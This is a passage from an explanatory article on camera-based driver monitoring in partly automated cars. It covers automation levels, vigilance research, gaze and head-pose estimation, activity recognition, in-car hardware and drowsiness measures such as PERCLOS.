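# Driver monitoring with deep learning, and whether it makes partly automated driving safer

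## What driver monitoring does in a partly automated car

A driver monitoring system (DMS) uses sensors and software to estimate the driver's state, and triggers a warning or a stronger response when that state looks unsafe. Current systems typically film the driver's face with a small camera on the steering column or dashboard, and software works out where the driver is looking and whether their eyes are open. European Union rules now require some driver monitoring in new cars, but the technology matters most in cars that steer and control their own speed while a person remains responsible for watching the road.

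Partly automated cars are common. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), a US National Transportation Safety Board report on two crashes involving Fords, includes a count of 2023 models from makers that represent 80% of the US passenger fleet. Of those cars, 54% had lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane, and 68% had adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car in front. The count excluded Tesla.

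### The levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck (2021), in *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring*, added the role of driver monitoring to that scheme, with roughly this result:

| Level | What the car does | What the driver does | What monitoring is for |
|---|---|---|---|
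| 0, no automation | Warns or helps for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives | Checking fitness to drive |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises | Checking fitness to drive and supervise |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road, responds to hazards, supervises the car | Checking that supervision continues |
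| 3, conditional automation | Drives under set conditions and requests a takeover when they end | May do other things, but must take over on request | Checking readiness to take over |
| 4, high automation | Drives within set limits and can reach a safe stop alone | Need not respond | Checking a driver who chooses to take over |
| 5, full automation | Drives everywhere | Nothing | None |

Level 2 cars went on sale in the mid-2010s and Level 3 cars in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). Level 4 cars are mainly robotaxis in a limited number of cities, and nobody sells a Level 5 car.

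At Level 2 the car works the pedals and does most of the steering, but the driver still has to spot hazards such as a stopped lorry or debris, judge whether the car is reacting to them, and take over if it is not. For example, above 65 mph the adaptive cruise control in Ford's BlueCruise does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of that system to react to a stationary car at highway speed in the dark either. The owner's manual does not specifically mention the 65 mph limit.

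A Level 3 car requests that the driver take over when necessary. A Level 2 car may keep driving towards an object it has not detected, or its automation may switch off without warning, so the driver has to notice the problem. This difference motivated the Level 2 trial of the *PADA-AD Test*, a standardised measure of how well drivers take over.

Level 2 comes in hands-on and hands-free versions, and BlueCruise offers both. The driver can use the hands-on mode on any type of road at up to 113 mph. A sensor measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel, and a visual alert appears if it detects none for 15 seconds. A camera also tracks the driver's gaze. The hands-free mode works only on certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, at up to 80 mph, and the car reverts to hands-on mode above that speed. In hands-free mode, only the camera monitors the driver. The driver may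 let go of the wheel in this mode but otherwise has the same legal and practical duties as in hands-on mode.

### Why supervision is hard

Long before cars could steer themselves, psychologists knew that people supervise machines badly. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. She concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She was writing about control rooms in process plants, where operators also stop checking a controller that has worked acceptably for a long time. One classic remedy was to make operators log the readings, but it did not help much because people can copy out figures without taking them in.

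Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured the effect in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people did three jobs in a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand. They also had to catch any faults on a set of gauges that an automatic routine missed. For some people the routine caught the same share of faults throughout, and for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine detected its failures substantially less often than the others did.

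*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an earlier run with 24 people. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten minutes. The automated routine caught either 14 or 9 of them, and the participant had ten seconds to notice each of the others. After 40 minutes, people whose routine varied were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. People whose routine was constant continued to catch a low share, and they did not fully catch up even when the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

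Somewhat surprisingly, it made no difference whether the constant routine caught 14 faults or 9. In this experiment sameness dulled the checking, though people often retell the research as "the more reliable the machine, the worse the supervisor". *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews other work that ties complacency to highly reliable systems. A motorway drive has plenty of sameness, and a car fails far less often than twice in ten minutes. Applying the result to cars is therefore a large extrapolation, though the problem is probably worse there.

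In the 1993 experiment, people monitored the gauges very well when that was their only task. Automation complacency, the habit of checking a system too rarely because it usually works, therefore seems to depend on something else competing for attention, such as a phone or navigation screen in a car. But removing those distractions would not fully solve the problem. In the simulator study *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants had nothing to do for 40 minutes but look for hazards while the car drove itself, and their detection rate still fell steeply. The results may differ because road hazards are rarer and less clearly marked than faulty gauges.

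Tests in production cars have had similar results. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2023), in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, with and without partial automation, and timed their responses to a repeated signal. Responses deteriorated more over the drive when the automation was on. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. A little under half of the studies took place on real roads. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road ahead and take up other tasks when the car was steering.

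It is less clear why they do so. A common explanation is underload, meaning that supervising demands so little that the mind drifts. *Underload on the Road*, a review by McWilliams and Ward (2021), centres on this idea. But Vasta and Biondi found no significant average difference in mental workload between manual and partly automated driving, with some studies finding higher workload under automation and others lower. The people in the 40-minute simulator drive also rated watching as demanding and stressful.

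### The states a system tries to recognise

Distraction is a shift of attention away from something safe driving needs and towards a competing activity. Visual distraction is looking away from what the driver needs to see to drive safely. Manual distraction is taking a hand off the controls to do something else. Cognitive distraction is thinking about something other than driving, which can happen with the eyes still on the road. Typing a text message involves all three. Hands-free automation makes manual distraction harder to define, because the driver may now rest an empty hand in the lap but still may not hold a phone.

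Inattention is broader than distraction and covers any case in which driving gets less attention than it needs, whether or not another activity is competing for it. A sleepy driver who stares straight ahead is inattentive but not distracted. This difference matters because a chime may bring a driver's eyes back from a screen, but it does not make up for a lack of sleep. Looking away from the road ahead is not always a distraction either, since drivers need to check their mirrors before changing lanes.

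Drowsiness is the urge to sleep, and it comes and goes over minutes. Impairment is a loss of driving ability caused by alcohol or other drugs. An impaired driver can be wide awake and looking at the road but slow to react. Mental workload is how much of a driver's mental resources a task uses, and too much or too little can harm driving. Unresponsiveness, unlike these states, describes what the driver fails to do. A driver who has fallen asleep or had a stroke does not respond to warnings, and the car's software can detect this without identifying the cause. If a driver ignores a series of escalating alerts, Ford's system eventually applies the brakes.

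### Indirect and direct monitoring

Driver monitoring infers attention and sleepiness from indicators, because no sensor measures either state itself. Halin and colleagues describe the field in terms of driver states, the indicators of each state and the sensors that detect those indicators. For example, a camera can detect blink rate, which is an indicator of drowsiness. Indirect monitoring infers the driver's state from the vehicle's steering torque, steering corrections, speed or lane position. Direct monitoring observes the driver's body with a camera or with physiological sensors that record signals such as heart rate.

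When a person steers the car, a system can monitor them indirectly through their steering, because a tired driver tends to drift and then correct. Once the car does the steering, this pattern no longer reflects the driver's state. The separate drowsiness alert on the Fords that the NTSB examined relies on variability in steering, so it works only while the driver is steering manually. Speed likewise gives no information about the driver while adaptive cruise control is setting it. Halin and colleagues conclude that vehicle signals lose their value as assistance features multiply, while signals from the driver's own body remain reliable.

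Level 2 systems still use steering-wheel torque to monitor drivers because measuring it needs no camera, but torque is weak evidence of attention. The sensor registers any force on the wheel, including that of an object the driver has hung on it, which *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes among the limits of torque-based systems. A driver can also rest one hand on the wheel while reading a message on a phone in the other, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in their logs without paying attention to the readings.

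Camera systems do better than those based on steering input, though there are few direct comparisons. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* (Biondi, Horrey and Donmez, 2023) describes an American Automobile Association test of four systems in Level 2 driving, two based on steering input and two on cameras. The camera systems were better at detecting distraction and disengagement, but none of the four was always right. Cameras are also limited because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, which a better lens would not change.

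### Neural networks, classifiers and training data

A neural network usually estimates the driver's state from the camera images. The network is a long calculation done in layers, and "deep" learning means that there are many layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Every unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as "turn negatives into zero", and passes the result on. Engineers set the weights by training the network rather than by hand. They give the network many examples, called the training data, together with the right answers, called the ground truth, and a procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors.

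A classifier is a model that chooses among fixed classes, such as "eyes on road" and "eyes off road". It normally gives each class a score, and a designer decides how high a score must be to trigger a response. Engineers evaluate the classifier on test data, which are examples not used in training.

A single picture is often not enough to judge a driver's state. At 30 frames a second, a blink lasting a fifth of a second produces six frames of closed eyes, any of which could also have come from a sleeping driver. A temporal model uses the order and duration of events. It can be as simple as a count of closed-eye frames over the past minute, or it can be another network trained to process a whole sequence.

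In *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling* (2026), Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues recorded four men driving a Level 2 Toyota Prius on public highways. A wristband measured each driver's heart rate, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows, turned each window into images, and used a network pretrained on a large image collection to sort the windows into four levels of awareness. They used 70% of the windows for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. Models built for one driver classified an average of 92.68% of the test windows correctly, while models trained on several drivers classified 54% correctly. Random guessing would get 25% if the four levels were equally common.

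The higher figure probably overstates how well the method works. Each 30-second window began three seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring windows shared 27 seconds of data, and the researchers split the windows at random between training and test sets. Many test windows must therefore have been nearly identical to windows in the training data.

### From sensor signal to avoided crash

To prevent a crash, a driver monitoring system must estimate the driver's state from a sensor signal and issue a warning, and the driver must then respond in a way that avoids the crash. Even a perfect classifier cannot prevent a crash by itself, because it only estimates the driver's state. If each of the four steps from signal to estimate, warning, response and avoided crash succeeded nine times in ten, the whole process would succeed about two times in three. Halin and colleagues observe that research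 deals almost exclusively with characterising the driver's state, and much less with deciding what to do about it.

A driver using partial automation at 70 mph might be reading a message on a phone while a car stands still in the lane far ahead. If the phone is just above the steering wheel, the driver's gaze points towards the windshield, so the software labels the driver attentive even if the camera has a sharp picture of the driver's face. If the phone is in the driver's lap, the software may correctly label the driver inattentive but still give no warning, because the driver looks up for an instant every few seconds and each look resets the timer. Even if a warning sounds, the driver may glance up without taking anything in and go back to the message.

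A driver may respond to a warning as the designers hoped, by looking up and braking, and still crash. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second. With a reaction time of a second and a half and firm braking on a dry road, it needs roughly 110 metres to stop, so a warning given 80 metres from a stationary car may come too late for braking to prevent a collision.

The drive can also end safely when every earlier step has failed and the monitoring system has done nothing. The stationary car may pull away, or emergency braking may stop the Ford.

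## Estimating gaze, head position and hand activity from cabin cameras

Turning camera images into an estimate of gaze, such as "looking at the centre screen", usually takes eight steps. Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early mistake tends to carry through to the end.

| Step | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and sensor | Near-infrared light reflected from the face | A greyscale image | Direct sun washes out the image |
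| Face detection | The whole image | A box around the face | No box when the head turns far or a hand covers the face |
| Facial landmarks | The image inside the box | Coordinates of points such as the eye corners | Points drift when a mask hides part of the face |
| Head pose | Landmarks and a 3D model of a head | Position and angles of the head | Unstable angles at extreme turns |
| Eye region | Image and landmarks | A close-up of each eye | Dark lenses, reflections or lowered eyelids hide the iris |
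| Gaze vector | Eye and face images, head pose | A direction in space | An error of several degrees |
| Gaze zone | Gaze vector, eye position, cabin layout | A label such as "windshield" | The wrong label near a border |
| Smoothing | The latest run of results | A steadier result | Delay, and short glances disappear |

Some networks combine several steps, for example by predicting the gaze zone directly from a face image. They have the same problems with light, head turns and hidden eyes.

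### From infrared light to head pose

Most cabin cameras use near-infrared light, which lies just beyond visible red, so they can film at night without dazzling the driver. LEDs or small lasers light the face at wavelengths of 850 to 940 nanometres, according to *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026). These lamps flash in short, bright pulses timed to the camera's shutter. The short exposure also lets in less sunlight, so a larger share of the light reaching the sensor comes from the lamps.

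Finding the face is fairly easy when the driver looks ahead. *Fast Computation of PERCLOS and Saccadic Ratio* (2015) describes road tests in which an early system found the face in 98.5% of daytime frames when the driver looked straight ahead and in 95% when the head was at an angle. At night, under near-infrared light, the figures were 98.2% and 94.5%. Newer systems use neural networks for this step. For *SGAP-Gaze* (2026), Sharma and Chakraborty trained a network on images of 481 drivers to find the face, eyes and irises.

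Gaze trackers tend to lose the driver's face at important moments. Shabani and Farhani (2026), in *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human–Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts*, recorded 10.5 hours of ordinary driving by ten people. A tracker on the windshield followed each driver's gaze, and eye-tracking glasses supplied the ground truth. The windshield tracker lost the head for 8.5% of the time, or about 54 minutes, mostly during large head turns such as shoulder checks and mirror glances. Software that treats a lost face as inattention would therefore warn drivers for checking their blind spot, while software that ignores lost faces would miss a driver who has turned round to talk to a child in the back.

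Once the software has found the face, it marks the facial landmarks and fits a 3D model of a head to them. The head pose is the position and rotation at which the model best matches the landmarks. It has three coordinates for the head's location and three angles for its turn, nod and tilt.

Head pose alone is a useful clue to gaze. *Driver Gaze Region Estimation Without Using Eye Movement* (2015) showed that a classifier could use it to sort gaze into six regions, because even small head movements differ between regions. But Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) observed in *What Do You See in Vehicle?* that people prefer to move only their eyes when looking at targets within about 20 degrees of straight ahead. A driver can therefore read a display just below the windshield while barely moving their head.

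Head pose also improves gaze estimates that come mainly from the eyes. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, trained the same gaze network with and without head pose. Adding it reduced the average error from 4.62 to 4.23 degrees on images from the collection used for training, and from 9.10 to 6.93 degrees on a different collection. The larger improvement on unfamiliar images is useful in cars, where each new driver produces images unlike those used for training.

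### Two ways to estimate gaze direction

Model-based estimation relies on a geometric model of the eyeball. An infrared lamp makes a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to that reflection. If the positions of the lamp and camera are known, software can use the model to calculate the gaze direction from the pupil and the reflection. This can be very accurate, but it needs a sharp view of both, and usually special hardware and careful calibration for each person.

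Appearance-based estimation uses a neural network to estimate gaze from an image of the face, the eyes or both, without an explicit model of the eyeball. The network outputs a horizontal angle and a vertical angle. It works with an ordinary camera and can use clues from the whole face when the eyes cover only a few pixels. Its weakness is that it depends on the training images. When Cao and colleagues tested their network on datasets it had not trained on, its average error ranged from about 7 to 24 degrees.

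Each training image needs a known gaze direction, which is hard to obtain in a car because eye-tracking glasses change how the face looks. Cheng and colleagues put numbered stickers on the windshield, mirrors, console and other surfaces, and used a separate camera to measure their positions. An infrared camera behind the steering wheel filmed the faces of 125 people as they looked at each sticker in turn and said its number aloud. The line from the face to the sticker served as the ground-truth gaze direction for 44,705 images. The participants were following instructions rather than driving, so the images include few of the quick, incomplete glances drivers make in real traffic.

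The best network had an average error of 6.71 degrees on people whose images it had not trained on. Gaze was hard to estimate partly because the eyes are small in the picture, and a deep network can lose their detail as it condenses the image layer by layer. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by using the output of early layers, which still hold fine detail, as well as later ones in the final estimate. Another, deeper network had almost the same average error, at 7.06 degrees, but only 11.7% of its estimates were within 2 degrees of the truth, compared with 22.1% for the best network.

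### What an error of a few degrees means

Angular error is the angle between the true gaze direction **g** and the estimated direction **ĝ**. Sezer, Küçük and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze4HRI*, give the standard formula:

α = arccos( (**g** · **ĝ**) / (‖**g**‖ ‖**ĝ**‖) )

The dot means multiplying the matching coordinates of the two direction vectors and adding the products, and the double bars mean the length of each vector. Suppose the driver looks straight ahead, so **g** = (0, 0, 1), and the estimate is **ĝ** = (0.0523, 0, 0.9986). Both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.9986, so the angle between them is 3 degrees.

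If the estimated gaze direction is wrong by an angle α, the estimated gaze point on a surface facing the driver at distance d moves by d × tan α. At 0.7 metres, an error of 3 degrees moves it by about 3.7 centimetres. This hardly matters when the driver is looking at the middle of the windshield, but near the border between the windshield and the instrument panel it can change the label from "eyes on road" to "eyes off road". The shift is larger on a surface that slopes away from the driver.

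An error of three degrees is also optimistic when the system has not seen the driver before. The network's average error of 6.71 degrees corresponds to about 8 centimetres, and nearly a third of its estimates were off by more than 8 degrees, or almost 10 centimetres.

### Calibrating to one person

Some of the error comes from anatomy, because the optical axis of the eye, which a camera can estimate from the pupil and cornea, differs slightly from the line along which the person sees. *GazeShift* (2026), a study of gaze tracking in virtual-reality headsets, reports that the angle between the two, called the kappa angle, varies from person to person. A general model can correct for the average kappa angle but not for an individual's. During calibration, the person looks at points in known positions so that the software can fit a personal correction.

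Fitting a correction to each person can make gaze estimates much more accurate. In simulator tests by Cao and colleagues, nine people each looked at 25 dots on a screen about a metre away. With individual corrections, the average error was 0.38 degrees on dots not used in the fitting. However, each person did all of this in one session and in much the same posture. Gaze is harder to estimate for someone who has moved the seat or slumped after two hours of driving.

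Results from smart glasses suggest that calibration can be fragile. *GazeAgent* (2026) reports a median error of 4.96 degrees for a general model and 3.51 degrees after a standard calibration. When the experimenters introduced a disturbance, the errors rose to about 5.2 and 5.1 degrees, so the standard calibration lost nearly all its advantage. A method that continually adjusted itself using the wearer's ordinary behaviour had an error of 2.61 degrees, and the disturbance added only 0.23 degrees. In *From Laboratory to Road* (2026), a correction measured indoors with a wearable tracker carried over better than the standard calibration did, substantially reducing the error in all 41 road scenes.

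Few drivers would agree to calibrate a gaze tracker by staring at 25 dots before setting off. A car could instead calibrate it during normal driving, and Sharma and Chakraborty describe a 2022 system that avoided manual calibration by learning the driver's gaze patterns. Such a system could learn a false pattern if the driver habitually looked at a phone in the same place.

### From a direction to a gaze zone

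Software can assign a gaze zone by extending the gaze line from the eye until it meets a surface. One system in *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) calculates where the line crosses the plane of the windshield. This requires the cabin's dimensions, which differ between car models. Cheng and colleagues avoided a full 3D model of the car by calculating where the line crosses three fixed planes at right angles to each other. A network then used those crossing points and the face image to choose among nine zones.

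This method scored 81.8% on average, compared with 79.4% from the face image alone. Scores varied widely, from 96.9% for the left-side mirror to 77.1% for the central screen and 42.1% for the rear-view mirror. The rear-view mirror probably scored low because it is small and close to the windshield zones. Confusing it with the windshield is fairly harmless, since drivers should look at both, but mistaking the central screen for the windshield is worse because it can hide a long look away from the road.

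The choice of zones also limits what the system can do later. *Gaze Preserving CycleGANs for Eyeglass Removal & Persistent Gaze Estimation* (2020) uses seven zones and puts "eyes closed" and "lap" in the same one. This makes sense for an alarm, because the driver is not watching the road in either case, but a system cannot use the label alone to tell a sleeping driver from one who is texting.

Zones also don't show which object the driver is looking at, as *TransGaze-Object* (2026) points out. A driver may face the windshield for ten seconds without looking at the stopped car ahead. Cao and colleagues try to identify the object by adding a second camera that faces the road. Their software divides the road image into objects and regions, maps the driver's gaze to a point in that image, and picks the most likely target near that point. In a simulator, where participants were told to look at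 highlighted objects, the software picked the correct object 96.27% of the time.

The task was harder on real roads, which the researchers tested using Toyota Research Institute's *Look Both Ways* (2022), a dataset of synchronised face and road videos with gaze measurements from eye-tracking glasses. After calibration on part of each recording, the software was right for 85.58% of looks at the road and 79.92% of looks at cars, people, bicycles, signs and traffic lights. For traffic lights alone, it was right 47% of the time. Its overall score was 84.8%, slightly below the 86.4% that a program would have scored by answering "road" every time. Such a program could not show whether a driver had noticed a pedestrian, so the overall score is a poor guide to how well the method works.

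The method also assumes that drivers look at things that matter. When the choice is close, it gives a person a weight of 1.5 and the sky a weight of 0.5. This improves accuracy for attentive drivers but could bias the results for inattentive ones, because a vague stare near a pedestrian would tend to count as a look at the pedestrian. Sharma and Chakraborty also feed the road scene into their gaze network, whose average error was about 30% lower than that of earlier models. Their network may have the same bias, since it was trained on data from 35 professional drivers who were presumably attentive most of the time.

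### Smoothing and missing data

Estimates from single frames fluctuate because of vibration, blinks and changes in light, so systems usually wait for several frames to agree. The system in *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (Ahsani and Khalaj, 2025) triggers an alert only if the network gives the same behaviour a probability of at least 0.75 in every frame for about a second. A shorter wait would trigger alerts sooner, but would also trigger more of them for harmless movements.

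When the face disappears from view, the software can hold the last gaze estimate, predict a new one or report the gaze as unknown. Shabani and Farhani compared the first two. Holding the last estimate gave a typical error of 334 pixels in an image 1,600 pixels wide. A network that combined the previous two seconds of gaze and head movement with the view of the road reduced this to 176 pixels, or 10.5 degrees. But the road view came from a camera on the driver's glasses, so it still showed where the head was pointing. When the researchers froze that view at the moment of the loss, the error was 12.9 degrees. Both errors are too large to distinguish neighbouring gaze zones reliably, so reporting "unknown" may be safer.

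### Sunglasses, masks, sunlight and camera position

Clear glasses barely reduce the accuracy of a good gaze network. The best network that Cheng and colleagues tested had an average error of 6.77 degrees with glasses and 6.63 without. Masks raised the error from 6.57 to 7.44 degrees, probably because they hide features that help the network estimate the angle of the head. With sunglasses, the error was 16.41 degrees, equivalent to a miss of about 21 centimetres at a distance of 0.7 metres.

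That average may combine two different situations. Ordinary lenses let most near-infrared light through, so sunglasses can look black to a passenger and almost clear to the camera. Lenses with a coating that blocks near-infrared light hide the eyes completely. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* warns that this can cause software that relies on the pupil to fail without any sign that something is wrong. Manufacturers therefore need to test several types of lens, and a useful system should detect when it cannot find the eyes.

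*In-vehicle alertness monitoring for older adults* (2022) found that moving the camera closer improved face detection for people without glasses. For people with glasses, it helped only up to a point, and detection got worse at the closest distance, about 72 centimetres.

Sunlight is harder to control in an experiment, and there are fewer measurements of its effect. During the 2015 road tests, direct midday sun saturated the camera's sensor and erased the features of the face. The developers fixed this with a better image sensor, according to *A Vision Based System for Monitoring the Loss of Attention* (2015). Sezer and colleagues varied an indoor lamp between 10% and 100% of full brightness and ran existing gaze networks without retraining them. One network's error stayed between 10 and 12 degrees, while another's ranged from 13 to 19. Networks trained on a dataset with a wide range of lighting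 and head positions were the most stable. However, dimming a lamp does not closely reproduce the effect of low sun flickering through trees.

Every camera position has a drawback. *Beyond Overt Reactions* (2026) compares views from the steering wheel, the rear-view mirror and the left A-pillar (the post beside the windshield). The wheel camera had the clearest view of the face, the pillar camera missed half of it, and the mirror camera sometimes missed the lower part. However, the driver's hands and the wheel rim can block a camera behind the wheel during a turn.

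The camera's angle matters for gaze networks too. When Sezer and colleagues used a robot arm to move a camera around people's faces indoors, one network's error rose from 11.5 to 14.4 degrees, while another's barely changed. Every network they tested failed when people looked steeply downwards, as drivers do when they look at a phone in their lap. A camera low on the steering column might do better because it films the eyes from below, but the experiment did not test that position.

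### Recognising what the driver is doing

Many systems also classify the driver's activity, because gaze alone cannot reveal a phone held in line with the road. The simplest approach applies a convolutional network to single frames. The network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Filters in the early layers respond to edges, and those in later layers to combinations of edges, such as a hand or a phone.

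A single frame may not show whether a hand beside the head is holding a phone or scratching an ear. Ahsani and Khalaj added separate classes for common lookalikes, such as touching the hair and using the control panel, bringing the total to 17. This raised the network's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.71 to 0.78, and adding the one-second rule raised it to 0.82. These figures should be read with some caution because the captions of the results tables read partly like instructions for filling them in.

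Video models also use movement. A 3D convolutional network slides its filters through time as well as across the image, so it can distinguish lifting a bottle from putting it down. Vijeikis, Dada and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Driver Monitoring Systems Based on Novel Multi-Task Fusion Algorithm*, used video of the face, body and hands to recognise ten activities, four hand positions on the wheel, and whether the driver was looking at the road. They give the example of changing gear, when a driver may briefly look away and take a hand off the wheel. A system that tracked only gaze might count this as dangerous.

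Transformers divide an image or video into patches and calculate how strongly each patch should influence the others. This helps to connect distant details, such as a hand near the ear and eyes turned towards the lap, but it can also connect unrelated ones. Vijeikis and colleagues describe a transformer trained on both activities and emotions that became worse at recognising left-handed phone calls and reaching behind, partly because of misleading links with emotion.

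Other systems first reduce the driver to a body pose, a set of coordinates for joints such as the wrists, elbows and shoulders. A small classifier can process these coordinates quickly, and they omit clothing and upholstery that might confuse the classifier in a new car. They also omit the object in the driver's hand, so drinking from a bottle and speaking into a phone can look alike.

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text, so engineers don't have to fix the list of activities in advance. *Zero-Shot Distracted Driver Detection via Vision Language Models with Double Decoupling* (2026) uses such models without training them on examples of distracted driving. In *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems*, Lerch, Mulugurthi and colleagues (2026) had three models describe videos of people in a car and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the descriptions out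 of 100. Before further training, the models scored 43 to 60 on broad descriptions and 26 to 49 on detailed ones. After further training on driver activities, the best model scored 91 on broad descriptions and 80 on detailed ones.

On a second collection of driver videos, the same training raised the score from 66 to 76. This score is the average of four grades. The descriptions became more complete, concise and relevant, but their accuracy, which matters most for a safety system, did not improve (71.4 before and 71.0 after).

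Smaller specialised models can still beat general ones. In *InCarEmo* (2026), a small model recognised distractions such as drinking and smoking with 81% accuracy, compared with 61% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 49% for GPT-4o. However, the small model had the advantage of training on the same dataset. The general models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

### Speed on in-car hardware

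The computer in a car has to be cheap, run cool and keep up with the camera. At 30 frames a second, it has 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Engineers often save time by quantising the network, which means storing its weights as small whole numbers instead of long decimals. Ahsani and Khalaj did this for their 17-class network. It ran at about 16 frames a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small low-cost computer, and at about 25 on a Google Coral board, which has a chip designed for neural networks. Their first version ran at only 5 to 8. These rates are all below 30, but 16 frames a second is enough for a rule that waits a full second before an alert.

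Speeds reported in research papers can mislead readers about what a car can run. *Enhancing road safety with DL vision* (2025) compares distraction detectors from the YOLO family, a widely used series of fast image-recognition networks. The medium-sized YOLOv8 took 3.4 milliseconds per image and the smallest took 0.9, or 1,111 images a second. Ahsani and Khalaj used a medium-sized network from the same family, which took 38 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi. The tasks and image sizes differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the hardware. In the YOLO comparison, moving from the medium to the large version raised the F1 score only from 0.898 to 0.899, so the larger network would be hard to justify in a car.

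Vision-language models need far more computing power. The best model tested by Lerch and colleagues contains a language model with about 7 billion weights, compared with 15.8 million in Ahsani and Khalaj's whole network. Lerch and colleagues also gave the model only about one frame per second to speed up their experiments, so a short glance at a phone could fall entirely between two frames. Such models may at first be more useful for labelling training videos than for watching the driver live.

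A small network can have a good average score and still do poorly on rare activities. *Deep learning approaches for driver distraction detection using driver facing cameras* (2025) compares 26 convolutional classifiers on images of 100 drivers. The lightweight ones were faster but less accurate on rare activities such as reaching behind the seat, which are among those a monitoring system most needs to detect. Networks trained on colour images from the front generalised better to other camera views and image types than those trained on near-infrared images. This is inconvenient for carmakers because their cameras need near-infrared light to work at night.

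## Detecting drowsiness, alcohol impairment and sudden illness

A camera that can find the eyes can also measure how far open they are, which is the main visible sign of sleepiness. But researchers have no reference for checking sleepiness like the windshield sticker they can use to check a gaze estimate. The share of crashes caused by sleepiness is also unclear. *Drowsiness Detection in Drivers* (2025), a review of deep-learning detectors, cites an estimate that drowsy driving played a part in 17.6% of fatal US crashes between 2017 and 2021. Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) report in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* that police records in Great Britain list fatigue as a factor in only 3.3% of fatal collisions. They consider this figure almost certainly too low, because it is hard to establish after a crash that the driver was tired.

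### What counts as sleepy

To train a drowsiness detector, engineers need a label for how drowsy the driver was during each stretch of driving. The simplest way to get one is to ask the driver. On the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting sleep), and a 7 means sleepy but able to stay awake without effort. Researchers also get labels from observers, brain recordings and lane-keeping.

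| Label | What it measures | Time it usually covers | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSS | How sleepy the driver feels | About five minutes | People judge themselves differently |
| Observer rating | How sleepy the driver looks on video | About a minute | Some people hide it well, and raters disagree |
| Electroencephalogram (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain, in which certain slow rhythms strengthen as sleep approaches | Seconds | Muscle movement, and large differences between people |
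| Lane-keeping | How much the car's position in the lane varies | Several minutes | Wind, bends, a phone |

These labels often disagree because they measure different things over different timescales. Sleepiness fluctuates, so a driver can have a two-second lapse that shows up in the EEG, recover, and then rate the whole five minutes as a 6 on the KSS. An experienced night driver may report an 8 and still hold the lane with effort. A wide-awake driver who is typing a message will drift in the lane much as a sleepy one does. Answering the KSS question also makes drivers slightly less sleepy.

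Observer ratings can also make a network seem more accurate than it is. If raters judge sleepiness from a video of the driver's face, and a network then learns from the same video, it learns to copy their ratings. It can score very well even if the raters are poor judges of sleepiness.

Researchers also have to choose a cut-off for counting a driver as drowsy. If a driver's KSS rating climbs steadily from 4 to 9 over a night drive, moving the cut-off from 7 to 8 relabels part of the drive as alert. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is still studying the minimum level of drowsiness that should trigger a response and how to induce or imitate drowsiness for a test, according to Lucaites in *An Update on NHTSA's Ongoing Human Factors Research Activities*.

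### Calculating PERCLOS

PERCLOS, short for "percentage of eyelid closure", is the share of a time window during which the eyelids cover most of the pupil. "Most" usually means at least 80%. For a camera, the formula is:

PERCLOS = 100 × (frames with at least 80% of the pupil covered) / (frames in which the eyes are visible)

At 30 frames a second, a one-minute window has 1,800 frames. Suppose that in this minute a driver makes 14 ordinary blinks that each cover the pupil for 3 frames (42 frames), makes six slow blinks of 21 frames each (126 frames), and closes both eyes once for a second and a half (45 frames). The pupil is covered for 213 frames in total, so PERCLOS is 213 / 1,800, or 11.8%.

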